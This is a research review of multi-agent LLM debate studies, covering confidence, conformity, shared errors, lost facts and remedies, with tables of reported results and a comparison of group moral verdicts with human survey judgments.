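Liu, Song and colleagues report that the agents' confidence grew over the debates. Each agent wrote its reasons and then a rating from 1 to 5, and the researchers measured confidence as the probability the model had given to that digit, rather than asking the agents how sure they were. On average, the logarithm of this probability rose from about −0.28 to −0.01, equivalent to a rise in probability from about 76 to 99 per cent. It rose whether or not the agent changed its rating.

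The cause of the rise is untested. By the last turn, the prompt contains the whole debate, probably including the earlier ratings, and a model that has read a number several times is likely to write it again. An agent that switches could also be copying its opponent's number. Removing the ratings from the transcript before the final turn would show how much of the rise comes from copying.

Another model scored each message from 1 to 5 for three kinds of appeal. Appeals to emotion fell from about 3.0 to 2.8, appeals to the speaker's authority or credibility from about 2.6 to 2.4, and appeals to logic from about 3.4 to 3.3. The researchers interpret this as a move to more tempered argument. But logic also weakened slightly, so the agents did not replace emotion with better reasoning. The prompt asked for 250 words in the opening statement and 200 in later turns, which left less room for any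 appeal. An agent that had come to agree with its opponent also had to explain why, which required no rhetoric. If these explanations are right, the probabilities could rise and the appeals weaken without one causing the other.

Agents that state their confidence also become surer. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 adversarial debates on six policy motions, pairing ten models. After each of three speeches, a debater privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning. Two well-calibrated debaters who had read the same speeches should give numbers that add up to about 100. The average bet was 72.9 after the first speech and 83.3 after the last, so two opponents' final bets added up to about 167 on average. In 61.7 per cent of debates, both final bets were above 75.

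Average confidence also rose, from 64.1 to 75.2, when a model debated a copy of itself and neither side had any advantage in ability. It still rose from 50.0 to 57.1 when the prompt also stated that each side had exactly a 50 per cent chance of winning. Asking debaters to consider how their opponent could win cut the rise to about three points. The debaters seem to have paid more attention to the case they were told to make. However, they were betting on whether they would win, and an agent can expect to win a debate without thinking that its side is right.

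### Does the most confident agent prevail?

Confidence, stubbornness and argument quality are easy to confuse. Confidence is how sure an agent is, measured by how sure it says it is or by the probability it assigns to its answer. Stubbornness is how rarely it changes its verdict when opposed, whatever the reason. Argument quality is how good its reasons are. The five studies measure different combinations of these.

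| Study | Confidence | Stubbornness | Argument quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Not measured | Choices changed after persuasion | Not measured |
| Liu, Zhu and colleagues | Self-rated firmness | Choices kept after debate | Not measured |
| Liu, Song and colleagues | Probability of the chosen rating | Opening rating kept, where agents agreed | Type of appeal only |
| Prasad and Nguyen | Private bets on winning | Not measured, since the sides were fixed | AI judges who often disagreed |
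| Wang and Koch | Probability of the opening answer | Shift after an opposing argument | A model's ratings of the arguments |

If one agent never changes its verdict and the other sometimes does, they can only agree on the first agent's verdict. GPT-4.1 won most of its disagreements over Reddit posts in this way, and nothing in those debates shows that it was more confident than its opponents or argued better. An agent can also be stubborn about a view that was not its own. When GPT-4o had adopted a planted answer and Wang and Koch then gave it an argument for its own answer, it kept the planted one in 26 per cent of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 47 per cent.

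The evidence that confidence makes an agent harder to move is mixed. ChatGLM2 kept its firm choices more often than its unsure ones. In Wang and Koch's data, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved significantly less toward the opposing view when its opening answer had a higher probability, but GPT-4o, Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5 showed no significant relationship. Even for DeepSeek-V3.2 the effect was modest, since an opening answer 50 percentage points more probable reduced the shift by about 8 points.

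The persona debates offer some evidence that more confident agents are not more persuasive. Of the four political groups, the authoritarian right was the most confident at the start, with an opening probability of about 80 per cent against 74 or 75 for the others, but it was among the least persuasive. French personas were the least confident of the six nationalities, at about 70 per cent, and among the most persuasive. These are averages over groups, so they could hide a link within individual debates. By the last turn, nearly every group was at 99 per cent, so differences in confidence at that point can't explain who won.

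Prasad and Nguyen also ran debates in which copies of a model could see each other's bets. The average bet rose by 10.7 points, compared with 11.1 when the bets were private. Facing a confident opponent generally did not make debaters doubt their chances. High confidence is also a poor sign of who will win, since two very confident debaters cannot both win. The experiment could not show whether the more confident side won more often, because the AI judges sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate.

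Prasad and Nguyen cite work by Agarwal and Khanna in which confident, wordy reasoning persuaded models to accept falsehoods. That result does not separate the effect of confidence from that of length. Instructing an agent to "be confident" does not isolate confidence either, because the agent will probably also change its arguments.

A cleaner test would take a finished argument about the ventilator, add either "I am 95 per cent sure" or "I am 55 per cent sure", and show each version to fresh copies of the same agent. Because the argument is identical and its author takes no further part, neither argument quality nor stubbornness could explain a difference. Half of the arguments should oppose the verdict that the model gives by default, so that a return to that verdict is not mistaken for an effect of confidence. Some agents should see the percentage without any argument, and others should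 simply answer the question twice. If 30 per cent of agents switched after the hesitant version and 40 per cent after the confident one, the experiment would need about 350 agents in each group to detect the difference reliably.

The test should also include weak arguments. If a confident sentence makes a bad argument as persuasive as a good one, a group's verdict could depend on how its agents phrase their certainty. If it makes only good arguments more persuasive, agents may be using confidence as a reasonable clue about how carefully the other agent has thought.

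## Why agents change their minds: tests of conformity, early agreement and mixed groups

Most researchers who study why agents change their minds use questions with known answers, such as exam questions, so they can tell whether discussion corrected an agent's mistake or led it to abandon a right answer. Confident wording may give a bad argument more weight than it deserves, but in a moral debate nobody can say for certain which arguments are bad. The findings therefore bear on moral dilemmas only indirectly.

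### When a majority deserves trust

The Condorcet jury theorem gives one reason to ask several agents instead of one. If three judges are each right 70 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time. A majority of eleven such judges is right about 92 per cent of the time. But if each judge is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2 per cent of the time, and adding judges lowers that further.

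Three copies of one model are far from independent, since a question that misleads one copy usually misleads the others. In the extreme case they always give the same answer, and the majority is right 70 per cent of the time, exactly as often as a single copy. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, place a group between these extremes by estimating its number of effective independent voters. For three agents the formula is

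n_eff = 3 / (1 + 2ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between one agent's being right and another's. A correlation of 0 gives three voters, 0.5 gives one and a half, and 1 gives a single voter.

Discussion raises ρ, the correlation between agents' errors, because agents that have read each other's answers no longer err independently. To improve the group's accuracy, discussion therefore has to correct enough errors to make up for the lost independence.

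### Unanimous and wrong

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, counted how often discussion ends in a shared mistake. They used three agents running on models from different companies (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B). The agents answered 4,158 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in fields such as law, physics and psychology, with up to ten options each. Each agent first answered independently. The agents then discussed the question for three rounds, and in each round they saw a summary of the others' reasoning and confidence.

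The agents disagreed at first on 1,963 questions, and on 469 of these (23.9 per cent) they ended up unanimously wrong. On another 117 questions they agreed on a wrong answer from the start. In total, 586 of the 4,020 unanimous answers were wrong, or about one in seven. The share was 5 per cent in mathematics and 32 per cent in law.

These figures show that unanimity is weak evidence of being right, even among models from three companies, but not that discussion caused the errors. Questions that divide three models are harder than average, and a vote before any discussion would also have got many of them wrong. Separating the effect of discussion from the difficulty of the questions requires a comparison with agents that think again without talking to each other.

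### Discussion against thinking again alone

Batra and colleagues made that comparison with groups of three copies of the same model, repeating it for three models of 8 to 10 billion parameters. Their 2,400 questions are split equally among knowledge, values and moral judgment, and safety, and 1,700 have a reference answer. In the debate condition, each agent read the other two agents' latest messages in every round. In the reflection condition, agents received the same prompts for the same number of rounds, but without the others' messages. The table covers only the non-numerical questions with reference answers.

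| | Qwen3.5 | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after debate, compared with a vote on the first answers (percentage points) | +1.2 | +0.5 (not significant) | +1.2 |
| Unanimous wrong answers, compared with reflection (percentage points) | +3.1 | +7.4 | +3.6 |
| Of 2–1 splits that became unanimous, share that ended on the first majority's answer (per cent) | 76 | 73 | 83 |

In a longer run, the agents went through twelve rounds on 600 questions. By the end, 94 to 99 per cent of the debating groups that had begun in disagreement were unanimous, compared with about 36 per cent of the groups that only reflected. The debating groups had 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters and the reflecting groups 1.70 to 2.10. By the formula, these figures correspond to a correlation of at least 0.9 after debate and 0.2 to 0.4 after reflection.

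A group that becomes unanimous more often will also be unanimously wrong more often, even if its accuracy stays the same. The increase in unanimous wrong answers therefore does not prove that debate made the answers worse, and the first row of the table suggests that debate made them very slightly better. The harm comes from reading the final agreement as three independent confirmations of one answer.

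Choi and colleagues, whose 2025 study traced most of debate's apparent gain to majority voting, also offered a theoretical reason. Under their assumptions, an agent's expected chance of being right does not change from one round to the next. In a simplified version, two agents are right and one is wrong, and in the next round each picks an answer with a probability equal to that answer's current share of support. Each agent then has a two-in-three chance of being right, so the expected share of right agents is still two thirds. If the group continues until it is unanimous, it has a two-in-three chance of ending on the initial majority's answer.

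The groups in Batra and colleagues' study ended on the first majority's answer 73 to 83 per cent of the time, somewhat more often than simple copying would predict. Either a majority has more influence than its share of the agents would suggest, or majority answers are easier to defend because they are more often right.

### What it takes to move an agent

An agent can change its answer because it thought again, because it saw what others had answered, or because it read their reasons. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions independently. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, the researchers had each agent reconsider three times, starting from its first answer each time. The first time it reconsidered alone, the second time it saw the other four agents' answers, and the third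 time it saw their answers and their reasoning.

This gave 5,200 cases. The table groups the changes by the least intervention needed to produce them, so an agent that changed its answer when reconsidering alone appears only in the first row.

| Least needed for a change | Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
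| Seeing the others' answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Seeing their reasons as well | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

In 1,687 of the remaining cases the agent never moved, and in 143 it changed in some other way.

More than a third of the agents changed their answers when working alone. An experiment without this control would have attributed many of those changes to discussion. The rate depends on the model. On the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its answer alone in 12 per cent of cases and Qwen3-Plus in 74 per cent. The rate also depends on the instruction. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8 per cent of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7 per cent when asked to reconsider.

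The agents in the last row, which held out against bare answers and moved only on reading reasons, went from right to wrong slightly more often than from wrong to right, though the gap of 20 cases is small enough to be chance. This is surprising because one might expect these agents to have the best record. Bare answers did slightly more good than harm, and most of the improvement came from reconsidering alone.

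Hao and colleagues call the changes in the second row strict conformity. The name fits this report's definition, since those agents had no arguments to go on, but it may overstate how much the others' answers mattered. Some of the 960 changes are probably noise, because an agent that kept its answer once when reconsidering alone might not have kept it a second time. A second solitary trial would show how many. Following others' answers can also correct mistakes. Among agents whose first answers had equal support, those that began wrong and had a right answer available moved to it about 33 per cent of the time, while those that began right adopted a wrong answer about 24 per cent of the time. The agents therefore had a modest tendency to move toward right answers, beyond the effect of how many others supported each answer.

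An agent's colleagues can only pass on a right answer if at least one of them has it. Of the agents that began wrong and stuck to their answers when alone, 49 per cent had no colleague with the right answer, and only 11 per cent faced a majority that had it. A separate experiment varied how many of an agent's four colleagues were right. The agent's accuracy was 5.6 per cent when none were right, 14.0 with one, 61.2 with two and 89.2 with three.

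Group accuracy barely changed. Majority voting on the first answers scored 76.2 per cent over all 4,900 questions. The score rose to 77.35 per cent after solitary reconsideration and was the same after full discussion, which used 57 per cent more text. Compared with solitary reconsideration, discussion corrected 107 group answers and made another 107 wrong.

### Good reasons, bad reasons and filler

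Hao and colleagues also came close to testing whether confident wording persuades. They took 500 cases in which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead and presented the correct answer to the agent as its own earlier answer. One other agent then gave a wrong answer in one of four forms. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each of three models adopted the wrong answer.

| What came with the wrong answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
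|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| A claim that it was correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| General text that did not address the question | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| A plausible but false argument | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

A bare claim of correctness made no difference to GPT-4o but swayed Qwen3-Plus substantially. Empty text that resembled reasoning helped to persuade GPT-4o but made DeepSeek-V4-Flash more resistant. Only the false argument persuaded all three models. It was also the longest message, so length may account for part of its effect. The cases overstate how easily GPT-4o is persuaded in general, because the researchers chose ones in which it was easily persuaded.

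Batra and colleagues measured how far a message from one agent shifted another agent's odds between its own answer and the sender's. With Qwen3.5, the final answer alone multiplied the odds of switching by about 1.8, and the reasoning without the final answer multiplied them by about 3.7. Depending on the model, reasoning accounted for 66 to 70 per cent of a message's influence on questions about values. This counts against the view that agents respond only to how many others hold an answer, though a paragraph of reasoning usually reveals its conclusion even without the final answer.

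An agent's account of what persuaded it, such as Agent 1's remark about recovery time in the ventilator case, is poor evidence of why it changed its mind. The arguments it read are a better guide. The researchers interrupted agents that had read the others' messages but not yet written anything, and made them answer at once. Among Qwen3.5 agents that were going to change their answer, 65 per cent already gave the new one, compared with 22 per cent of those that changed during solitary reflection. The figures were 52 and 35 per cent for Llama, and 49 and 13 per cent for Gemma. In many debates, then, agents switched before they wrote their explanation. An early decision can still be sensible, because a model processes the arguments as it reads them.

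The researchers also labelled another agent's message as the reading agent's own earlier answer, without changing the wording. This raised the odds that the agent would give that answer by a factor of between 2.1 and 3.7. Part of the inertia in the Reddit debates may therefore come from the harness, which labels one of the messages as the agent's own.

### Agents that give way and keep the premise

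People sometimes agree aloud but disagree in private, as some students did in Asch's experiments. Asking agents for a private verdict cannot fully settle whether they do the same, because the discussion is still in the prompt. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) instead examined the model's internal state.

The researchers used questions with a hidden middle step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. A model has to get from the church to Spain and from Spain to Madrid, but nobody in the conversation writes "Spain". The agent first answered alone. Then three scripted agents gave the same wrong answer, "Rome", and the agent answered again. As it began to write, the researchers decoded its internal state with a tool called the Jacobian lens, which ranks every word in the vocabulary by how strongly that state favors producing it. They counted a hit if "Spain" ranked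 among the top 100 of more than 128,000 entries. The score is the hit rate for the original country minus the hit rate for an unrelated one, so 0 means no trace and 1 means a trace every time.

The scores below are for agents that gave in and answered "Rome". Ni and Zou ran the experiment both with the agent's first answer visible in the conversation and with it hidden.

| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Score | Gave in, first answer hidden | Score |
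|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Gemma 4 | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

Agents that had yielded often still represented the step that led to their original answer, and this held for all four models when that answer was hidden. Whether agents could see their original answer also changed how often they yielded, with the largest change in the smallest Qwen model.

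The trace of "Spain" is not enough to show that these agents secretly believed "Madrid", because a model might work out "Spain" just by reading the question, whatever it then decides to answer. However, reading the question does not always produce the trace, which nearly vanished in three of the four models when a coordinator ordered agents to give a particular answer. When the researchers artificially strengthened the "Spain" signal in agents that had given in, the original answer came back in up to 41 per cent of cases for the small Qwen model and 19 per cent for the larger one, compared with 8 and 9 per cent when they strengthened the signal for an unrelated country. The same intervention did nothing in Gemma or Llama. The evidence for something like private disagreement is therefore reasonable for the Qwen models and thin for the other two.

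In free discussions among copies of one model, a vote based on the hidden signals was no more accurate than the stated answers, except in the later rounds for Qwen3.6-27B, whose stated answers collapsed for reasons the researchers could not explain.

### How a slight lean becomes a consensus

Conformity can also turn a weak preference into a strong one without any agent being persuaded. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* explains this with the physics of magnets. Each atom in a magnet tends to line up with its neighbours, while heat changes its direction at random. Below a critical temperature, the neighbours' influence outweighs the heat, and nearly all the atoms point the same way.

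Agents choosing between two options take the place of the atoms. Let m be the balance of the group, from −1 when all choose one option to +1 when all choose the other. From one round to the next it changes according to

m(next) = tanh[(λ · z · m + h) / T].

Here λ is the strength of conformity, z is the number of other agents each agent sees, h is the model's own lean, and T is the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and +1.

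With T at 1 and the lean h at 0.1, m is about 0.1 without conformity, a split of 55 to 45. With the same lean, the group settles at about 60 to 40 if λ·z is 0.5, and near 95 to 5 if λ·z is 1.5. The tipping point is where λ·z/T equals 1. Because z grows with the size of the group, adding agents brings the group closer to that point, whereas in the jury theorem more judges are better.

In small groups the tipping point becomes a gradual rise, but experiments showed the same pattern. Ten agents building investment portfolios at a low temperature turned an initial preference for American shares into a consensus within one or two rounds. At higher temperatures the preference did not become dominant.

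The theory also predicts that mixed groups will be steadier. Agents on different models differ in their leans and levels of conformity, so they don't all tip at the same point. The test used groups of three at a temperature of 1.2, on a choice with no right answer. Over a range of artificially added biases, m ended between −0.7 and 0.5 in groups of identical agents (all GPT-4.1, all Llama or all DeepSeek) and between −0.5 and 0.2 in mixed groups.

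The fitted conformity of the GPT models was below zero. This agrees with GPT-4.1 rarely changing its position in simultaneous Reddit debates, but is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that three GPT-4.1 agents amplified weak biases through conformity. Agents in the controlled experiments saw each other's choices without reasons, so the fitted model describes only the influence of choices, not arguments.

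### Facts that drop out of the discussion

Human groups often fail to use facts that only one member knows. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle information divided among them, using 710 moral disputes from "Am I the Asshole" on which human judges disagreed and 1,044 news stories about contested public issues. GPT-5 split the background of each case into short factual statements and marked as critical those whose omission could change the judgment. Each agent received some of the facts and a starting position, yes or no, and the group talked for three rounds. Another model then checked which facts still appeared in the agents' messages.

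The table gives the share of critical facts that still appeared somewhere in the group's messages for the Reddit cases, when every agent read all the other agents' messages.

| Model | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 60% | 47% |
| Gemini 3 | 93% | 85% | 77% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 95% | 85% | 78% |

As the agents' positions converged, they mentioned fewer of the facts. An agent that omits a fact in round 3 has not necessarily forgotten it, since it may consider the fact settled. But agents that wrote for three rounds without talking to one another dropped far fewer facts. On the news stories, GPT-4.1 dropped 19 per cent of the critical facts when writing alone and 68 per cent in discussion. The facts that agents kept were more general than those they dropped. GPT-5 judged that the facts remaining after round 3 would give a misleading picture of the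 Reddit dispute in 64.5 per cent of cases.

Telling agents to be stubborn kept their positions apart but did little to keep the facts in the discussion. Assigning a persona to protect dissent can therefore leave two agents disagreeing long after both have stopped mentioning what they disagreed about.

Mixing models seemed to help more, though most of the advantage probably comes from including Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 rather than from the mixture itself. On the news stories, groups made up of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 60 per cent of critical facts, while groups of three GPT models of different ages kept 36 per cent. Groups of Gemini 3 alone kept 65 per cent, Qwen 3.5 alone 72 per cent and GPT-4.1 alone 32 per cent. The average of those three is 56 per cent, close to the mixed groups' 60.

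Wan and colleagues also tested groups on uncontroversial Reddit cases that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts. The groups got 19.2 per cent of them wrong. This figure is an upper limit on the harm caused by lost facts, because the groups could only do worse than the single model on cases chosen this way, and agents assigned a wrong position at the start had to change their minds to reach the right verdict.

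### Remedies

The remedy that takes the least compute is to collect independent answers and vote without discussion. Choi and colleagues' results support this, as do the small gains from discussion that Batra and colleagues and Hao and colleagues found. If the agents do discuss, the decision rule matters. *Voting or Consensus?*, which varied only that rule, found that voting did 13.2 per cent better than consensus on reasoning tasks, while consensus did 2.8 per cent better on knowledge tasks. More agents improved the results, and more rounds before the vote made them worse. In *L-MAD*'s legal cases, the better rule depended on the size of the model.

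Another obvious idea is to tell agents to think independently. Hao and colleagues predicted which agents were most likely to adopt another's answer and gave the top fifth this instruction. Harmful changes fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, and accuracy did not detectably change. When the researchers gave the instruction only to agents that had started out right, accuracy rose by 14.6 points among those most at risk of switching, but identifying which agents were right required the answer key.

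A group can also pass doubtful cases to a person. Wang and colleagues had each agent give a probability for every option and averaged them. Using questions with known answers, they set a cut-off so that the options above it would include the right one about 95 per cent of the time. If exactly one option cleared the cut-off, the system acted on it. Otherwise it flagged the case for a person to decide. Among cases that ended in unanimity, this flagged 82 per cent of the wrong answers and 32 per cent of the right ones. A simple rule, to act only when the top option averaged at least 95 per cent, did almost as well, flagging 79 per cent of the wrong answers and 27 per cent of the right ones. In law, the method flagged 97.5 per cent of the wrong answers and 95.9 per cent of the right ones, so a person would have had to decide nearly everything.

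He and colleagues found that about a quarter of outvoted agents were right, and tried to detect these cases so that the majority could be overturned. They trained a small classifier, which is not a language model, on 22 features of each debate, such as whether the minority kept bringing new arguments and whether agents had switched without giving a substantive reason. When it overturned a majority, it was right 81.2 per cent of the time. A language model that read the same debates and ruled on them did more harm than good, probably because it shared the debaters' blind spots. The classifier produced a net gain on all six benchmarks, but a loss was nearly impossible because the researchers chose the threshold for each benchmark to maximise the gain there, and a high enough threshold overturns nothing.

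### How far this carries over to moral questions

Three of these remedies require someone to know the right answers, whether to set Wang and colleagues' cut-off, train He and colleagues' classifier or aim Hao and colleagues' instruction. There is no answer key for who should get the last ventilator. One could instead use cases on which nearly everyone agrees, but a classifier that learned from those easy cases when to side with the minority might be useless on disputed ones, which are the cases people want help with.

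The findings about how agents influence each other transfer better to moral dilemmas because they do not depend on there being a right answer. Agents change their verdicts when they reconsider alone, they grow more alike as they talk, and many settle on a verdict before they write their reasons. None of this seems specific to exam questions. Batra and colleagues directly observed the influence of reasoning on questions about values, and the magnet model came from choices that have no right answer. Studies of the utilitarian boost and of persuasion in moral debates should therefore include a group that reconsiders alone for the same number of rounds. Most have not, although Keshmirian and colleagues' self-debate came close.

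The jury theorem transfers worst to moral questions, because it assumes that each agent does better than chance, and nobody can check that. If a model leans the wrong way on some dilemmas, as it might if its training made it too tolerant of harm, a larger group of copies will give the wrong verdict more reliably. Tests that use exam questions can also make conformity look worse than it is in ethics, where other people's verdicts can be a reason to doubt one's own. That reason is much weaker when the verdicts come from copies of one model.

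Without an answer key, one can still judge how a group reached its verdict. *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures for this, including one for premature consensus. Each agent states its position from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) in every round, and the measure compares the largest single-round drop in disagreement with the total drop. Suppose three agents start at −2, 0 and 2. If they move to −1, 0 and 1 and then all to 0, the largest drop is half of the total and the score is 0.5. If they all move to 0 in round 2, the score is 0, which marks a collapse into premature consensus.

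Pitre and colleagues report that their measures agree with human judgments of debates better than consensus does, and that better scores are associated with correct answers on questions that have them. But a group can agree quickly because one argument was decisive. If the agents had all dropped the case for the nurse as soon as they read that she would not recover in time, the measure would have counted that as a collapse.

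Many facts in a moral dilemma can be checked, such as the nurse's recovery time, even though the dilemma itself has no reference answer. A more direct test is to divide the facts among the agents, as in the committee whose members each knew one reason against choosing the nurse, and see whether the final justification includes all of them. If the group votes for the nurse and nobody mentions that she has resigned, the verdict rests on a false assumption, whichever theory of fairness is right.

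## Group verdicts compared with human moral judgments

When a dilemma has no agreed answer, researchers can still check whether a group of models chooses what most people would choose, whether its verdict stays the same when the case is told differently, and whether its reasons are good. A group can do well on one of these standards and badly on another.

### Agreement with surveyed people

The Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars, collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Todorov, Müller and colleagues used these decisions to score groups of agents in *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*. Five agents, each running a different model (Grok 4 Fast, Qwen3, Llama 3.3, GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek), judged 1,000 dilemmas in which a car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups. Each agent voted privately, and if the votes differed, the agents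 debated for up to five rounds. They agreed from the start on 364 dilemmas and by the end on 947.

The four researchers work at the University of Groningen. Their paper is undated but cites work from September 2025, so they finished it then or later. A co-author hosts it on a personal website, and it does not seem to have appeared in a journal or at a conference. Its numbers therefore need more checking than those of a reviewed study, and its tables are detailed enough for readers to do some of that checking.

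The scoring starts from the average marginal component effect (AMCE). This measures how much one feature, such as being human, raises the chance that the car spares someone, averaged over everything else that varies between dilemmas. If people spare the humans in 80 per cent of the dilemmas that set humans against pets, they spare the pets in 20 per cent, and the AMCE for species is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The mean absolute difference (MAD) is the average gap between the agents' AMCEs and people's, ignoring which is larger. Here is an invented example with two features:

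| | Humans spared over pets | AMCE | Young spared over old | AMCE | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 0.6 | 75% | 0.5 | |
| Agents' private votes | 85% | 0.7 | 60% | 0.2 | (0.1 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.2 |
| Group verdicts | 100% | 1.0 | 65% | 0.3 | (0.4 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.3 |

The group has moved closer to people on age but further from them on species, and its overall score is worse.

Todorov and colleagues found a similar result across nine features, with a MAD of 0.209 for the pooled private votes and 0.315 for the group verdicts. They attribute the rise to "norm collapse", in which debate reduces graded preferences to simple rules such as "always save humans". Agents that started in the minority mostly gave way, and their odds of switching were about 27 times those of other agents.

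### How much of the drift is norm collapse

The paper's tables make it possible to work out the AMCEs behind these scores. Six of the nine are below.

| The car spares | People | Private votes | Group verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over animals | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| High status over low | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Fit over unfit | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
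| Young over old | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Norm collapse describes the first two rows well. In the next two, the groups moved further from human judgments because the agents' preferences weakened. After debate, their preference for saving a doctor over a homeless person was only about half as strong. This counts as a loss under the MAD, which compares the agents with people's survey answers. But those answers can be morally wrong, and many people would call the change an improvement, including some who chose the doctor when they had only a few seconds to answer a question illustrated with a car.

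Even in the first two rows, little of the difference between private votes and group verdicts may be due to debate. An AMCE of 0.62 for species means that the private votes spared the humans about 81 per cent of the time. If five agents each did so independently, a simple majority vote would spare the humans in about 95 per cent of dilemmas, for an AMCE of about 0.9. Voting without discussion would then produce most of the rise from 0.62 to the groups' 0.95. Models do not vote independently, so the true figure may be lower. The study did not report a majority vote on the private answers, which would have shown how much of the rise was due to debate.

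The comparison with pooled votes also makes the agents' private votes look closer to human judgments than they were individually, because pooling cancels opposite leanings. When each model is scored alone, the average MAD of the private votes is 0.277, and only Qwen3, at 0.111, was closer to people than the pool. After debate, all five models scored between 0.305 and 0.320. This was much worse for Qwen3, slightly worse for Grok and GPT-4.1 mini, and better for Llama and DeepSeek.

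The paper probably gives the wrong sign for the preference about whether pedestrians obey the law. Its figures show that the groups strongly preferred to spare pedestrians who were breaking the law. But in its sample debate, four agents vote to spare three elderly people who crossed legally rather than three jaywalking children, and give the legal crossing as their reason. Qwen3, the only model whose reported private votes favoured law-abiding pedestrians, votes to spare the children. Reversing the sign would lower the two MADs to about 0.13 and 0.24 and leave the gap between them unchanged.

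The deeper problem is that the human average reflects how opinion is divided. If 79 per cent of people would spare the humans, a group that always does so agrees with the majority every time, yet it has a higher MAD than a group that saves the pets in one dilemma out of five. A low MAD suits a system meant to reproduce the spread of public opinion, but it is a strange target for one that has to give a verdict on a particular case. Todorov and colleagues do not claim that the group verdicts were morally worse, and they point out that the human participants judged alone. Nobody knows what the same people would have chosen after talking.

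Their result does not conflict with *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), which found that discussion improved agents' collective accuracy in four domains and that the improvement persisted in the agents' private answers. That paper defines accuracy as closeness to a correct answer, and the Moral Machine dilemmas have no correct answers.

### How often a verdict changes without any discussion

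Rewording a case or rearranging the prompt may change a model's verdict, so any claimed effect of discussion has to be larger than the effect of such changes. To measure that effect, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, had four models judge 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole" and then judge altered versions of them.

Some alterations were trivial, such as a remark about the weather. Others retold the story in the third person, or kept the first person but removed the forum's jargon. The researchers also left some posts unaltered and changed the prompt, either asking for the explanation before the verdict or moving the instructions into the system message, a separate part of the prompt for standing instructions. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed, except in the first column, which gives the percentage of posts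 on which three identical runs did not all agree.

| Model | Identical runs | Trivial edits | Retelling | Explanation first | Instructions moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 21 | 39 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2 | 7.1 | 22.8 | 13 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4 | 8.2 | 27.0 | 27 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 30.2 | 30 | 21 |
| All four | 8.3 | 7.5 | 24.3 | 22.8 | 22.5 |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that trivial edits change the models' verdicts no more than ordinary noise does. This is probably a little generous, because three runs have more chances to disagree with each other than one new run has to differ from the usual verdict. The last two columns rest on 100 posts per model, so each figure could be off by up to ten points. Even so, GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model when nothing changed and the least consistent when its instructions were moved.

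Retelling a dilemma in the third person can reasonably change a verdict, since the new account may imply different things about what someone intended. Other changes in verdict are harder to defend. In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models said nobody was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him.

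Random changes mostly cancel out in an average, so noise alone is unlikely to produce something like the utilitarian boost, but changes caused by the prompt do not cancel. Across all the prompt experiments, including one that gave the model the story and let it answer freely, 1,715 verdicts moved from blaming the writer to clearing them and only 395 moved the other way. A study that uses different prompts for solo agents and groups could therefore find a consistent shift that discussion did not cause. Avoiding this requires giving solo agents the same prompt layout as the group. Todorov and colleagues used one prompt throughout but did not let agents reconsider alone.

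Models that reason at length before answering were not clearly less likely to change their verdicts. Four of them, including DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, changed 19.4 per cent of their verdicts overall. In the Reddit debates, Claude changed its verdict on 28 per cent of posts when debating GPT-4.1, far more than random variation between runs would explain. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict on 3 per cent, no more than identical runs would produce.

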